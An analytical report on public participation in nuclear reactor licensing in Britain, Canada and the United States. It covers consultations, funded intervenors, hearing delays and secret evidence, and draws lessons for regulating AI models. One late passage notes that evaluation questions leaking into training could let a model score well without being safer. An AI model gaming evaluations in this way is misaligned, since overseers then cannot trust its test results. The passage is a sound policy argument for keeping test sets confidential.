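The best example of a further check began when someone at an online event asked about alpha particles, a form of radiation that is particularly harmful if its source gets inside the body. The agency answered that a pressurised water reactor discharges too little alpha activity to detect. The questioner responded with a table from a United Nations scientific committee, which listed particles that such reactors had released into the air. The agency read the accompanying text and found that none of the substances it named emits alpha particles. It then checked the calculated contents of the reactor's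 cooling water and found that the alpha activity was about a millionth of that from corrosion products. The agency's answer did not change, but it now had a publicly available calculation to support it.

This was a good result for the questioner, even though nothing changed. It took some persistence and a little-known document, and it shows that the agency was willing to reopen a point when given a specific reason.

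Other respondents raised points that the regulators had already taken up. One worried that the reactor's estimated discharges were no lower than those of earlier designs. The agency had already asked the company about this and accepted its explanation. Another, a qualified auditor of management systems, doubted that the company properly controlled changes to its design. The agency had found shortcomings in this area earlier in the assessment, raised a Regulatory Observation about them, and closed it after inspecting the designer's records again. It is reassuring that an outsider working from the consultation papers noticed a weakness that the inspectors had also found. But influence is very difficult to measure in cases like this, because the auditor's letter might have made the agency more careful before it closed the Observation, or might have made no difference.

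Some replies only made the decision clearer. One respondent objected to the agency's phrase "appear to be adequate". The agency explained that it examines only a sample of a company's arrangements, so it has to qualify its conclusion. Anyone who had thought GDA was a complete check of the design could learn from this answer that it is not.

Two respondents correctly pointed out that the company had described seawater cooling in GDA, while the developer at Bradwell in Essex, where the company hoped to build the reactor, was consulting local people about cooling towers. The agency replied that it does not assess the effects of cooling water until there is a real site, so the difference did not affect its approval.

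The agency's conclusions changed between the consultation and the decision. In January 2021 it listed six potential GDA Issues, which would have allowed only an interim approval if they remained open. By January 2022 it had closed all six after further work by the company, and it gave the design a full approval with 45 Assessment Findings for a future operator. A response with strong new evidence could therefore have affected the decision. Most respondents had twelve weeks to produce such evidence, working from a document that six of them called too technical, while the company's engineers had a year and full access to the design.

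One respondent, the Food Standards Agency, a government body, had the means to test the figures. It made its own estimate of the radiation doses people might receive, and its results broadly agreed with those of the company and the Environment Agency. This did not change the finding, but it gave the public a better reason to believe it. A parish council would have had to hire someone to make such an estimate.

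The Environment Agency already publishes a table showing where it dealt with each response. Adding a column for what, if anything, each response changed would save readers from searching the replies to find out.

### What Canada's regulator learned about funded intervenors

If lack of money is the main problem for outsiders, interventions should be better in Canada, where the regulator has paid for some of them since 2011. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Participant Funding Program Evaluation Final Report* (2015) covers the first three years. The regulator's own evaluation staff wrote it, using documents, surveys and 24 interviews with managers, staff connected with the programme, and members of the committee that reviews applications. The groups interviewed did not include the commissioners, apart from the president, although the submissions are meant to help them.

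Funding helped people to take part. Of 69 recipients, 39 answered a survey. Thirty of them said they could not have participated without the money, and eight said they could have participated only partly. Two-thirds felt that the Commission had heard their concerns, and several of the rest were still waiting for a postponed hearing. One wrote that some commissioners had seemed concerned, but "when it came to decision time, it did not matter". The regulator ran this survey itself, and recipients who hoped for another grant may have answered more favourably. A separate survey by an outside firm had similar results, but only 11 of the 50 applicants it approached replied.

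Of the 24 people interviewed inside the regulator, 20 thought the programme was on the right path. Many also worried that working-level staff did not fully support it, because they saw it as extra work that added no value. It would have been useful to interview those staff properly. In Britain, some of the strongest doubts about public comments came from people close to the technical work.

To find out what the commissioners made of the submissions, the evaluators counted the questions each intervention prompted at seven hearings between 2011 and 2014. They counted questions the commissioners put to the intervenor, the company or the regulator's staff. About 17 per cent of the interventions were funded, but these prompted 44 per cent of the 1,467 questions.

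Several of these hearings were about uranium mines and had few intervenors, which left more time for each. The two hearings about power reactors are a better guide. One was about refurbishing the four existing reactors at Darlington and the other about renewing the licence at Pickering, both in Ontario. The table gives the average number of questions per intervention.

| Hearing | To the intervenor: funded | To the intervenor: unfunded | To the company and staff: funded | To the company and staff: unfunded |
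|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darlington refurbishment | 3.0 | 1.9 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| Pickering renewal | 2.2 | 1.8 | 14.8 | 2.2 |
| All seven hearings | 6.4 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 2.8 |

At the two reactor hearings, the commissioners asked the company and the staff far more questions about what funded intervenors had said than about what other intervenors had said, though they did not question the funded intervenors themselves much more than the others. This is roughly what we would expect if the funding had helped people raise points that needed an answer.

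This does not prove that the money was responsible. The review committee chooses the most promising applications, so the funded groups might have done well anyway. The unfunded interventions may have included many short letters of support, which give a commissioner little to ask about. A submission can also attract questions because it is wrong, and staff told the evaluators that some interventions contained technical errors. Most importantly, questions do not always lead to safety improvements. A commissioner could ask the company several questions about an emergency pump, be satisfied with every answer, and require no changes.

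The strongest evidence of an effect on safety comes from the Pickering hearing in May 2013. The Canadian Environmental Law Association received $4,500, as it did most of the work itself and had asked for money only for junior law clerks. It argued that the company and the local authorities had not shown that they could evacuate people after a severe accident, or that they had given residents potassium iodide, which helps protect the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine. The commissioners asked 12 questions about these objections, and the Commission's decision called the submission "a thorough review of emergency management in Ontario". According to the CNSC's evaluators, much of what the Commission later directed on off-site emergency planning reflected the discussion the association had started.

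If that is right, $4,500 bought a change in what the regulator required, which is a large effect for a small sum. But staff had picked this case as an example of an effective intervention, so it is weak evidence about the others. The Fukushima accident had also happened only two years earlier, and the Commission probably had its own reasons to examine emergency plans closely. The association also relied on comparing plans and public duties with what the authorities had actually done, which is work that lawyers do well, rather than on finding a fault in the reactor.

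The programme had much less success with scientists. An outside firm approached 269 people who the regulator hoped would apply, and 48 replied, nearly all from universities. Of these, 37 had never heard of the programme and only two said they would definitely consider applying. Some interviewees at the regulator wanted more scientific submissions, but the programme usually opened shortly before a hearing, so in practice applicants could only present original research they had already finished.

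The programme had a budget of $2.8 million over the three years and spent about $506,000. Over the same period applicants asked for nearly $1.2 million, and the review committee recommended paying 43 per cent of it. Some of the requests may have been excessive, and it was the committee's job to cut those down. But the regulator left about $2.3 million unspent while some applicants said they could not afford the consultant they wanted.

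The evaluators recommended announcing opportunities much earlier, so people would have time to do research. Managers accepted this and promised a five-year plan and a way to handle proposals for multi-year research. Ten years later, the awards for the new Darlington reactor were still mostly small sums for reviewing documents.

### What American intervenors have changed

American rulings make it easier to see what caused a change. New York State's challenge at Indian Point led to further accident analysis, and the first contention at Turkey Point produced the missing wastewater figures. Both improved the evidence for a decision without changing the plant.

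The appeal board's praise for intervenors in the River Bend case is broader, but it is more than fifty years old, and being the first to raise an issue is a smaller achievement than getting a pipe moved.

These cases can't show how often intervention works. Counting rulings wouldn't show it either, because a company that expects an awkward contention may correct its application before anyone files one. In that case, opponents would have made the plant safer without winning a ruling or appearing in the record.

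### Would funding give Britain the expert comments it lacks?

Funding would deal with only one of the three obstacles that Icarus described. People still could not dispute ONR's draft findings on accidents, and the Environment Agency would still consult late in the assessment. A paid expert who comments that late, on a subject that another regulator handles, will have no more effect than a volunteer.

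Grants to participants could still help with the shortage of expertise. A local campaign group, a borough council and a town council were among those who told the Environment Agency that its documents on the UK HPR1000 were too technical. Bodies like these know what worries people near the site and could use a grant to hire someone who understands discharge limits. However, Canada's eligibility rules would exclude the two councils.

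The Canadian results suggest that a British fund would bring in better-prepared campaign groups and perhaps a few consultants. They give much less reason to expect many university engineers. Attracting them would take earlier notice, larger sums and probably payment for their time, which the PFP does not offer to salaried people.

Some of the attention that funded groups received in Canada may also have come from the public hearing rather than the funding. GDA has no public hearing.

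The two evaluations cannot separate these causes because neither compared what happened to the same design with and without paid critics. Icarus looked at unfunded comments, mostly about environmental questions, on a generic design. The Canadian evaluators looked at hearings on mines and existing reactors, and compared groups a committee had chosen with groups it had not.

Britain could get better evidence fairly cheaply. During the Rolls-Royce consultation in 2027, the regulators could offer a few grants for independent reviews of particular subjects, including some in ONR's remit. If more qualified people applied than the fund could pay for, the regulators could choose among them by lot, then record what each funded and unfunded comment led to. This would separate the effect of the money from the effect of picking the best applicants, which the Canadian figures do not do, although the result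 would not be conclusive with so few grants.

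## Whether public participation slows approval

Outside comments have seldom changed a safety finding, so it matters how much time they take. A regulator can easily justify listening to the public if this doesn't lengthen the review, but less easily if it delays a power station's start-up by a year.

The delay caused by public participation is the time it adds to a review, though people often confuse this with the review's total length. If a regulator invites comments for twelve weeks while its engineers are still checking the cooling system, the approval comes no later unless someone raises a point that the engineers then have to investigate. If the regulator invites comments only after the engineers have finished, the consultation delays the approval by twelve weeks.

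### One reactor before three regulators

The BWRX-300 is a useful test because regulators in Britain, Canada and the United States have all reviewed it in the past few years. The applicants were OPG in Canada and, in the United States, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned power company that wants to build the reactor at Clinch River, near Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The British dates below come mostly from the Environment Agency's *GDA Step 2 of the GE Vernova Hitachi SMR* (2025). The American dates come mostly from the NRC's project web page, *Clinch River*, and World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026).

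| | Britain | Canada: Darlington | United States: Clinch River |
|---|---|---|---|
| First application | December 2022, to the government | October 2022 | April and May 2025, in two parts |
| Start of formal review | 25 January 2024 | After the application in October 2022 | July 2025 |
| End | 11 December 2025 | 4 April 2025 | 29 September 2026 |
| Time since first application | 3 years | About 2½ years | 17 months |
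| Scope | Fundamentals of the design, at a generic site | Construction of one reactor at a real site | Construction of one reactor at a site that already had an early site permit |
| Public steps | Written comments to the company, December 2024 to August 2025 | Hearing on the old environmental assessment, January 2024; licence hearing, October 2024 and January 2025 | Chance to seek a contested hearing, to 15 September 2025; comments on the draft environmental statement, to 22 December 2025; public hearing, 13 August 2026 |
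| Outcome | No fundamental shortfalls found; no permission to build | Construction licence with three hold points | Construction permit |

Britain's process took the longest, at 36 months from the first application, although it involved the public least and did not grant permission to build. The government spent the first 13 months deciding whether the company was ready, before the regulators started. The regulators' own work took a little under 23 months.

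These totals measure different things. The British regulators looked only at the fundamentals and left some difficult work for later. For example, the company proposed not to sort and separate certain radioactive wastes, including used resins from cleaning the plant's water. The Environment Agency was not convinced that this met the British requirement to use the best available techniques, and raised a Regulatory Observation. Two of the Observation's nine actions were complete when the review ended. The other seven must wait until somebody wants to build the reactor in Britain, and they may lead to design changes.

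The Canadian and American regulators decided whether a company could build a particular plant, which is a bigger decision. But both had done some of the work before their formal reviews began. The CNSC had already reviewed the design separately for its vendor, and the NRC had looked at parts of the design before TVA applied. TVA had also held an early site permit for Clinch River since 2019, which covered site safety, environmental impact and emergency planning. Most of the argument about whether the site was suitable therefore took place before the 17 months began.

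Three environmental groups, two of them acting jointly, had tried to join that argument. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board considered their petitions in its *Memorandum and Order* (2017). Citing Clinch River as an example of a fast, uncontested approval leaves out this earlier stage.

The speed of an approval is also a poor guide to when a reactor gets built. OPG's reactor, which went through the most public hearings, is already under construction. TVA had not announced a construction date when it received its permit, and was still negotiating with partners over who would share the cost. In Britain, the BWRX-300 lost the government's competition to choose the country's first small modular reactors.

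### Clinch River, where nobody asked for a contested hearing

The NRC says its review of Clinch River took 14 months, counting from July 2025, and finished four months early. Ho Nieh, the agency's chairman, said this was "what the new NRC looks like", according to Newsroom America's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026). TVA still needs a separate operating licence before it can load fuel.

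Opponents had two months to ask for a contested hearing, and none did, according to the NRC's *Tennessee Valley Authority; Clinch River Nuclear Site, Unit 1; Notice of Hearing*. Clinch River therefore shows how quickly the NRC can work when it has no contentions to decide, but not whether it can handle a contested reactor case in the same time. It also didn't test the new rule on contested hearings, which took effect more than two months after the NRC issued the permit.

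People could still comment, and at least one of these opportunities probably didn't delay approval. They had until 22 December 2025 to respond to the draft environmental impact statement. The NRC planned to finish its environmental review in April 2026, seven months before its safety review, so the safety review would have still been under way without the comment period.

The compulsory public hearing may have added a little time. The NRC (2026) promoted its redesigned hearing as a way of "bringing people into the licensing process earlier". However, the Clinch River review was nearly over when the agency adopted the new format, and the hearing took place in August, after staff had finished their safety evaluation and recommended the permit. The public could send written comments until 27 August, and the permit followed a month later.

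The staff had expected to finish the safety evaluation by 14 December 2026, according to S&P Global. They finished it in June, about six months early, but the permit came only four months early. The last stage, which included the hearing, seems to have used up some of the time the staff had saved. This should happen less in future, now that the NRC plans to hold the meeting early in a review.

### How much time the Darlington hearing added

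The Canadian hearing also came near the end of the review. Its first part was on 2 October 2024, and CNSC staff had to file their documents 30 days before. They must therefore have completed most of their assessment by early September, almost two years after OPG applied. The Commission issued the licence seven months later.

Public participation can explain only part of the seven months, because the commissioners would have needed time to read the case and question OPG even if no one else had come. Skipping the second part of the hearing, held in January so that intervenors could speak, might have saved a few months, but the review would still have taken more than two years.

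OPG also needed a separate decision on whether the site's old environmental assessment covered the BWRX-300. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission heard arguments on this over three days in January 2024. The licence hearing depended on the result, as the Commission noted when it announced its funding awards. The extra step could have delayed the project, but staff could review the licence application in the meantime, so it is hard to say whether it did.

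### Long British reviews and the two-year target

The British regulators' indicative timetable for a full GDA is 48 months: 12 for Step 1, 12 for Step 2 and 24 for Step 3. The UK HPR1000 took 60 months under the older process. The regulators planned 57 months for the Rolls-Royce reactor (12, 16 and 29 for the three steps), but the assessment will now take longer.

Public comments probably did not cause these overruns. The UK HPR1000 drew few comments, and the company wrote the replies itself. The regulators finished nine months after the Environment Agency's consultation closed, but the company needed that time to resolve the six potential GDA Issues. Without the consultation, the approval would probably have come at about the same time.

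The regulators blame delays on late or changing submissions, while the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce put more of the blame on complicated regulation. Regulators have an interest in blaming companies, but there is some truth in both explanations, and neither has much to do with the public. Companies also pause assessments for their own reasons, as Westinghouse did for several years with the AP1000.

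The Rolls-Royce assessment looks like an exception only because the agency must reach its findings before it can consult on them, and it did not reach them on time. The consultation is now one of the last steps and could push the decision about a year past the original end date. If the findings had been on time, the agency could have held the same twelve-week consultation without delaying the decision.

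The regulators now aim to assess a design in two years. This target excludes Step 1, so the cut is smaller than it appears. The fair comparison is with the 36 months in the indicative timetable for Steps 2 and 3, or the 45 months planned for Rolls-Royce.

The cut is still large, and it leaves little time for consultation. If the Environment Agency again allowed twelve weeks for responses and nine months to reach a decision, it would have to publish its provisional findings about a year into the assessment. At present, that point is the end of Step 2, before specialists have examined much of the evidence. The agency would have to consider the responses faster or consult on less complete findings.

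The regulators met the tight schedule for the BWRX-300 review, but it left the public with only drafts to read for most of the comment period. GE Vernova Hitachi put the final versions of its safety and environmental reports online in August 2025, the same month that public comments closed, so anyone who wanted to comment on the final text had a few weeks at most.

### What the NRC expects to save

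Contested hearings are where participation can cause the longest delays. In March 2026 the NRC estimated that its proposed rule would let it complete most contested cases in 8 to 14 months. It broke the hearing down into stages in the NRC's *Proposed Rule* (2026), a staff presentation for a public meeting:

| Stage | Under the old rules | Under the proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to admit the petitioner and any contentions | Typically 5½ months | 4 months or less |
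| Waiting for the staff to finish their review | Often a year or more | None, where practicable |
| Taking evidence and ruling | Typically 9 months or more | 4 to 5 months or less |
| Total, if the staff review takes 18 months | Up to 27 months | 8 or 9 months |
| Total, if the staff review takes a year | Up to 20 months | 7 months |

Under the old rules, if the staff took 18 months to review a reactor, the board would admit a contention after about five and a half months, then wait about a year for the staff to finish. It would take another nine months to hear the evidence and rule. If the law required the hearing to end before the company could get its licence, the hearing would delay the licence by up to nine months.

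Under the proposed rule, the board would decide when the staff were about halfway through their review. The hearing would be about 18 months shorter, but the licence would arrive only about nine months sooner, because the company would still have to wait for the staff to finish. Contested hearings could therefore cause real delay, and much of it came from the NRC's decision to hold hearings after its review instead of during it.

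When the agency announced the final rule in October, it expected most cases to take about a year and the simplest about six months, Newsroom America reported. The one-year estimate is longer than the rule's 262-day target for the most complex cases, possibly because it allows for appeals or late contentions.

The NRC also estimated what the proposed rule would save between 2026 and 2030. Applicants would save $21.5 million, the agency's adjudicatory staff $14.8 million, its technical staff and lawyers $13.0 million, and petitioners $2.7 million. After the small cost of writing the rule, the net saving would be $51.7 million, or about $10 million a year. The agency later dropped two of its proposals, so the final rule's savings may differ.

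More than half of the projected savings would go to the NRC, and only about 5% to petitioners. Petitioners have less to save because they spend less. Some of their saving may come from doing less, for instance because they receive fewer documents to read.

If people request a hearing in about 15 cases a year, as the NRC expects, applicants' savings over five years would work out to roughly $290,000 per case, which is small compared with the cost of a reactor. But the estimate mainly counts the cost of people's time. It leaves out what a company gains by selling electricity nine months sooner, which could be far more.

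### Whether to blame the hearings or the applications

Critics of contested hearings also worry about uncertainty. Most applicants will never face a contested hearing, but a company that borrows money to build a reactor has to plan for the possibility. Under the old rules, an opponent could sometimes delay a licence by filing a new contention late in the review, even if the contention had no merit. In March the NRC proposed to stop this by treating a late contention as pending only after a board had found good cause for it. The agency also admitted that hearings sometimes ran well past its milestones, which were not binding.

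Pillsbury, a law firm that represents applicants, applauded the agency's efforts. Such firms have an interest in shorter hearings, but the rule on late contentions was a real weakness, because a company with a sound application could lose months to an objection that a board would eventually reject.

Companies may instead cause much of the delay themselves, by submitting incomplete applications or changing them later. The NRC lent this some support by saying that parties often file new contentions in response to amended applications. This happened at Turkey Point, where a complete environmental report would have avoided the first round of litigation over the wastewater.

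Turkey Point also shows how hard it is to say what delayed a licence. The case was before the board for more than six years, but the board spent most of that time waiting for the staff's final environmental impact statement. It ruled about two months after hearing the evidence.

Staff review also took most of the time in the two more recent cases. The NRC accepted TerraPower's application to build a Natrium reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, in May 2024. The staff finished their safety evaluation about 18 months later, on 1 December 2025, which was about eight months early, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower’s Natrium Reactor*. The Commission's review, hearing and vote took another three months. At Clinch River, the staff took about 11 months and the rest of the process again took about three.

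In all three cases, the technical review took most of the time, and the NRC finished Kemmerer and Clinch River early because its staff worked faster than planned. An agency that wants quicker approvals can probably gain more from complete applications and enough reviewers than from reducing public participation. But three cases are too few to settle whether participation slows approval, and a determined opponent with several good contentions might have made either of the recent reviews much longer.

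The three months at the end would matter more for an AI model. They are a small part of a reactor review that lasts a year or two, but they could be longer than the entire technical review of a model whose developer wants to release it soon. A regulator of AI models would have to take public comments and hear objections while its specialists were still testing the model, and would need to give outsiders something to read before testing was finished.

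## What outsiders can see when the evidence is secret

Some of the documents in a reactor review would help a saboteur, a weapons programme or a competitor, so none of the three countries publishes everything. If the decisive calculation is redacted, even a critic with plenty of time can do little more than comment on the company's conclusions.

### What companies and regulators withhold

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's rules for public comments define what a company may withhold in a British design review. Sensitive nuclear information is, roughly, information about enriching uranium and any information about nuclear sites that has to stay secret for national security. It might include which wall an attacker would have to breach to reach the emergency pumps. Commercially confidential information is a trade secret, or something else the company marks as confidential, whose release would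 probably harm its business. Export control information is what someone would need to develop, make or use nuclear goods that governments restrict. These categories can overlap. For example, a method for making fuel could be both a trade secret and subject to export control.

American rules use other labels. Safeguards Information includes security measures and the location of certain equipment vital to a plant's safety, according to the Department of Energy's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information*. Less sensitive material, including companies' proprietary information, is called Sensitive Unclassified Non-Safeguards Information.

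The reason for secrecy affects who can safely read a document. A signed confidentiality agreement protects a trade secret fairly well, because the owner can go to court over a leak. It is less adequate for the location of vital equipment, because a leak could help someone attack the plant.

### Britain: the company blacks out its own documents

In GDA, the company redacts its own documents before publishing them. On the UK HPR1000 website, the reactor's promoters say that some documents may contain sensitive material and that they "made judgements on areas to be redacted". The regulators can read the full versions, so the redactions don't weaken their assessment, but they make that assessment harder for anyone else to check.

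If part of the answer to a public comment is secret, the company should answer as far as it can and explain why it has left something out. It must also keep its published documents online for as long as the approval is valid, currently ten years, so people who live near a site chosen later can read them too.

A company has an interest in marking too much as confidential. The rules for comments include no way to challenge a redaction, although the regulators oversee the process and could presumably press the company. A critic could ask a regulator for the document under freedom of information law and appeal against a refusal, but the comment period might well be over by then.

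### Canada: the commissioners weigh secrecy against openness

In Canada, the Commission, not the applicant, decides what stays secret in a hearing. Its Rules of Procedure let it protect information that involves national or nuclear security, that the owner has consistently kept confidential, or that could endanger someone if disclosed. The Commission must also find that the need for protection outweighs the public interest in an open hearing.

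This protection for openness is weaker after the hearing. At Darlington, for example, OPG's analysis of an aircraft crash was not due until after the Commission had issued the licence. The staff's promise to release documents on request does not cover confidential ones, and a study of what an aircraft would do to a reactor building may well be confidential. With no further hearing before construction proceeds, critics may have no chance to ask the commissioners to weigh the public interest.

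### The United States: full documents for those who sign

In the United States, opponents can get the full documents if they agree to keep them secret, sometimes before they become parties. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's notice *Tennessee Valley Authority; Clinch River Nuclear Site, Unit 1; Construction Permit Application* (2025) gave anyone who planned to intervene ten days to request sensitive documents. They had to show how the permit might harm them and explain why the public versions were not enough to write a contention.

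The NRC staff then had ten days to decide whether the person was likely to have standing and had a legitimate need for the documents. If the staff refused, the person could appeal to a judge within five days, and a company could do the same if it objected to a release. Anyone who obtained the documents had at least 25 days to file a contention based on them.

Ten days is very short for a volunteer, who would have to find the notice, work out which missing pages mattered and argue for access to them before reading much of the application.

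Once a board has admitted an intervenor, it can issue a protective order setting the terms on which the parties share secret documents. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Protective Order* of December 2017 governed the earlier dispute over the Clinch River site. It let a group's lawyers, experts and members read proprietary documents in full if the documents were relevant to an admitted contention and each reader had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Readers could use the documents only in that case, and their own notes became secret too. They had to return or destroy everything within 45 days of the end of the case.

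The order also let opponents dispute a claim of secrecy. If the two sides could not agree within 20 days, an opponent could ask the board to release the document. The document's owner then had to show that it contained a trade secret or confidential business information, and the board decided whether, on balance, secrecy was justified. This rule is better than Britain's because the company has to justify its secrecy to someone outside the company.

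### The concrete at Seabrook

A case about the Seabrook reactor in New Hampshire shows what opponents can achieve when some of the evidence is secret. In 2009 the owner, NextEra, found cracks consistent with a chemical reaction that makes concrete expand. It later asked the NRC to approve a method, based on large-scale laboratory tests, for analysing the damage. C-10, a local group with more than 700 members, argued that the tests did not represent what was happening in the plant's concrete, and that NextEra's plans for monitoring it were therefore inadequate.

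The NRC staff approved the change in March 2019. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board heard the evidence over four days that September and ruled in August 2020. In its *Initial Decision (Ruling on the Reformulated Contention)* (2020), the board found that parts of the plan, as they stood, did not give reasonable assurance of safety. It formally ruled for NextEra but added four licence conditions. One required the company to check, every six months, certain devices that measure the concrete's expansion. NextEra had planned to check them first in 2025 and then every ten years, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Issues Seabrook Decision* (2020).

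This is stronger evidence than the Turkey Point and Indian Point rulings that outsiders can improve safety, because it changed how the owner must look after the plant. But it concerned an existing reactor and a problem the owner itself had found.

Part of the argument took place out of public view. In *Supplemental Testimony of Victor E. Saouma, Ph.D Regarding License Conditions in LBP-20-09* (2020), C-10's expert, Victor Saouma, asked the board to change the new conditions. The document was marked as possibly containing proprietary information. The board's decision also used such information, so the public waited three weeks for a redacted version. That November, the board withheld an entire later ruling while the parties proposed redactions, a process it expected to take two weeks, according to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum (Providing Instructions for Redactions)*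 (2020).

Some opponents dislike this bargain. In a 2004 case about a uranium enrichment plant, the NRC staff wanted the parties to sign non-disclosure agreements while the agency checked its files for security risks. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, objected that this would close the whole proceeding to the public, and wanted the board to suspend the schedule until the files were available again. The group had a point, because campaigners who sign can't tell their neighbours what the evidence was, even though seeing it helps them make a better case to the judges.

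### What each approach lets an outsider check

A regulator can have a redacted safety case published, show the full version to a few people who promise to keep it secret, or publish only its own findings.

Anyone who reads a redacted safety case can check whether the argument makes sense and whether the company has missed a subject. At Seabrook, a reader could have asked whether concrete in a laboratory behaves like a wall that has stood near the sea for decades, but could not have worked out the answer because the measurements were blacked out.

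An expert with the full version can check the measurements and repeat the calculations. Everybody else has to trust the expert, so it matters who chooses the experts. Local people will find an expert chosen by an opponent easier to believe than one chosen by the company.

If the regulator publishes only its findings, outsiders can check which subjects it covered and whether its conditions follow from its reasons, but they can't tell whether it interpreted the evidence correctly. At Seabrook, the staff had already approved the plan that the board later found inadequate. If C-10 had seen only the staff's conclusions, the ten-year interval would probably have remained in place.

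A regulator can also combine these approaches. C-10 had to raise its objections before it became a party, so it probably based most of them on public documents. It could then pursue them in a hearing that also considered the secret evidence. Without a public version, the group might not have known what to ask for.

### Sorting the evidence about an AI model

An AI developer's safety case would also contain secrets, and a regulator would have to treat them differently depending on what they were. One possible division is:

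| Evidence | For everyone | For a few experts bound by secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A description of the model and who can use it | Supervised use of the model, without a copy to take away |
| Test results that could help an attacker | What the testers tried, how serious the result was and what the developer did about it | The method, in enough detail to repeat the test |
| Trade secrets in training | A summary of anything that affects safety | The relevant documents, under a protective order |
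| Evaluation questions | The subjects, the scoring rules, some samples and any retired questions | The full set in current use |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they have no close equivalent in a reactor's safety case. Anyone who steals them has a copy of the product, while a thief with a reactor drawing would still have to build the reactor. Outside experts can learn a lot by running the model under supervision, so most of them would find a right to test it more useful than a right to hold the weights. Some developers publish their weights, and those weights don't need to be kept secret.

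Companies already give some people more access than others. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that it would at first limit the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). That may be a sensible way to release a dangerous tool, but when testers are checking a safety case, the regulator or the critics should choose at least some of them, since a company could otherwise pick people it expected to be lenient.

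Trade secrets in training are the closest match to the secrets in reactor cases, and most of the terms of the 2017 order would suit them. Finding readers might be hard, however, because many of the people who know how to train a frontier model work for a competitor or may soon do so, and they would probably remember good ideas after returning the documents.

A regulator approving AI models would have to keep its evaluation questions secret from the developer. If the questions get into the training data, deliberately or by accident, the model may score well without being any safer. This differs from a reactor review, where the applicant holds most of the secrets and outsiders want to see them. The AI regulator could show the questions to independent experts without showing the developer, and publish them once it had written replacements.

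Test results that could help an attacker are the hardest to deal with, because outsiders have the most reason to check the most alarming results. Two AI companies faced this problem in December 2026, when they had to decide how much to say about weaknesses in encryption.

### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

Anthropic had published attacks on cryptography before. In July its researchers used a Claude model to find better attacks on two algorithms and described them in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little risk.

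Even then, one attack was much easier to check than the other. The cryptographer Matthew Green's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. Anyone with the code could see whether it worked. The other result was a subtler speed-up of attacks on a reduced form of AES, a widely used cipher. A computer-checked proof can help with such a result, but an expert often still has to confirm that it proves the right statement.

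The public can check almost nothing about the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December, although they affect cryptography that people rely on now. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, but they restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that they did not name any affected algorithm.

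There is a good reason to withhold the methods, because replacing cryptography takes time and attackers could use a published method before defenders had finished. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their schedules for replacing their own cryptography by several years, and still don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027.

The public had to rely on official conclusions instead. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA on its own called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The Rupture Brief notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both may be true, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, but outsiders had no evidence to judge by. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi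 and Kay, 2026) reported that the conflicting warnings that week unsettled markets.

The day before the joint statement, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argued for careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, especially when defenders need time to respond. She opposed slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest, but her point about other researchers making the same discoveries is strong. Anthropic and OpenAI cited it to defend their own work.

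Goldwasser also attributes much of modern cryptography's strength to open inquiry and independent review, and wants AI laboratories to coordinate with cryptographic researchers as well as security agencies. In their statement, the companies describe working closely with the government but do not say whether any independent cryptographers have reviewed the findings, so the public cannot know whether any have done so privately.

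A regulator could improve on this without revealing the weaknesses. It could ask several cryptographers with no ties to either company to read the findings under a protective order, then publish their names and their opinion of how serious the danger is. It could also set a date to review whether the findings should stay secret. The Clinch River order required readers to return or destroy the documents, which suits a trade secret that may stay valuable for decades. A weakness in encryption becomes much safer to publish once important systems no longer rely on that encryption, although anyone who had stored old encrypted messages might still be able to use the weakness to read them. Publishing a full account then would let outsiders check whether the companies and the government had judged the danger correctly.

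## What current proposals for approving AI models say about the public

No American law yet requires a company to get approval before it releases an AI model. Several members of Congress and the heads of the biggest AI companies want stronger rules. They have thought hard about who should test a model, but less about people outside the companies and the government who think the tests missed something.

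### Approving a model or blocking it

A reactor company can't start building until the regulator agrees. Under most of the AI proposals, a company could release its model unless the government stepped in. Objectors are better off under the reactor rule because the company has to persuade the regulator, and any doubt counts against the company. If the government can only block a release, objectors have to persuade officials to do so, probably in a hurry and without having seen the evidence.

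In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning roughly AI that exceeds human abilities or could disempower humanity. Their bill would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress.

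Senate negotiators preferred to give the federal government the power to block unsafe AI models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would also have given AI companies a duty of care and overridden state AI laws. The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

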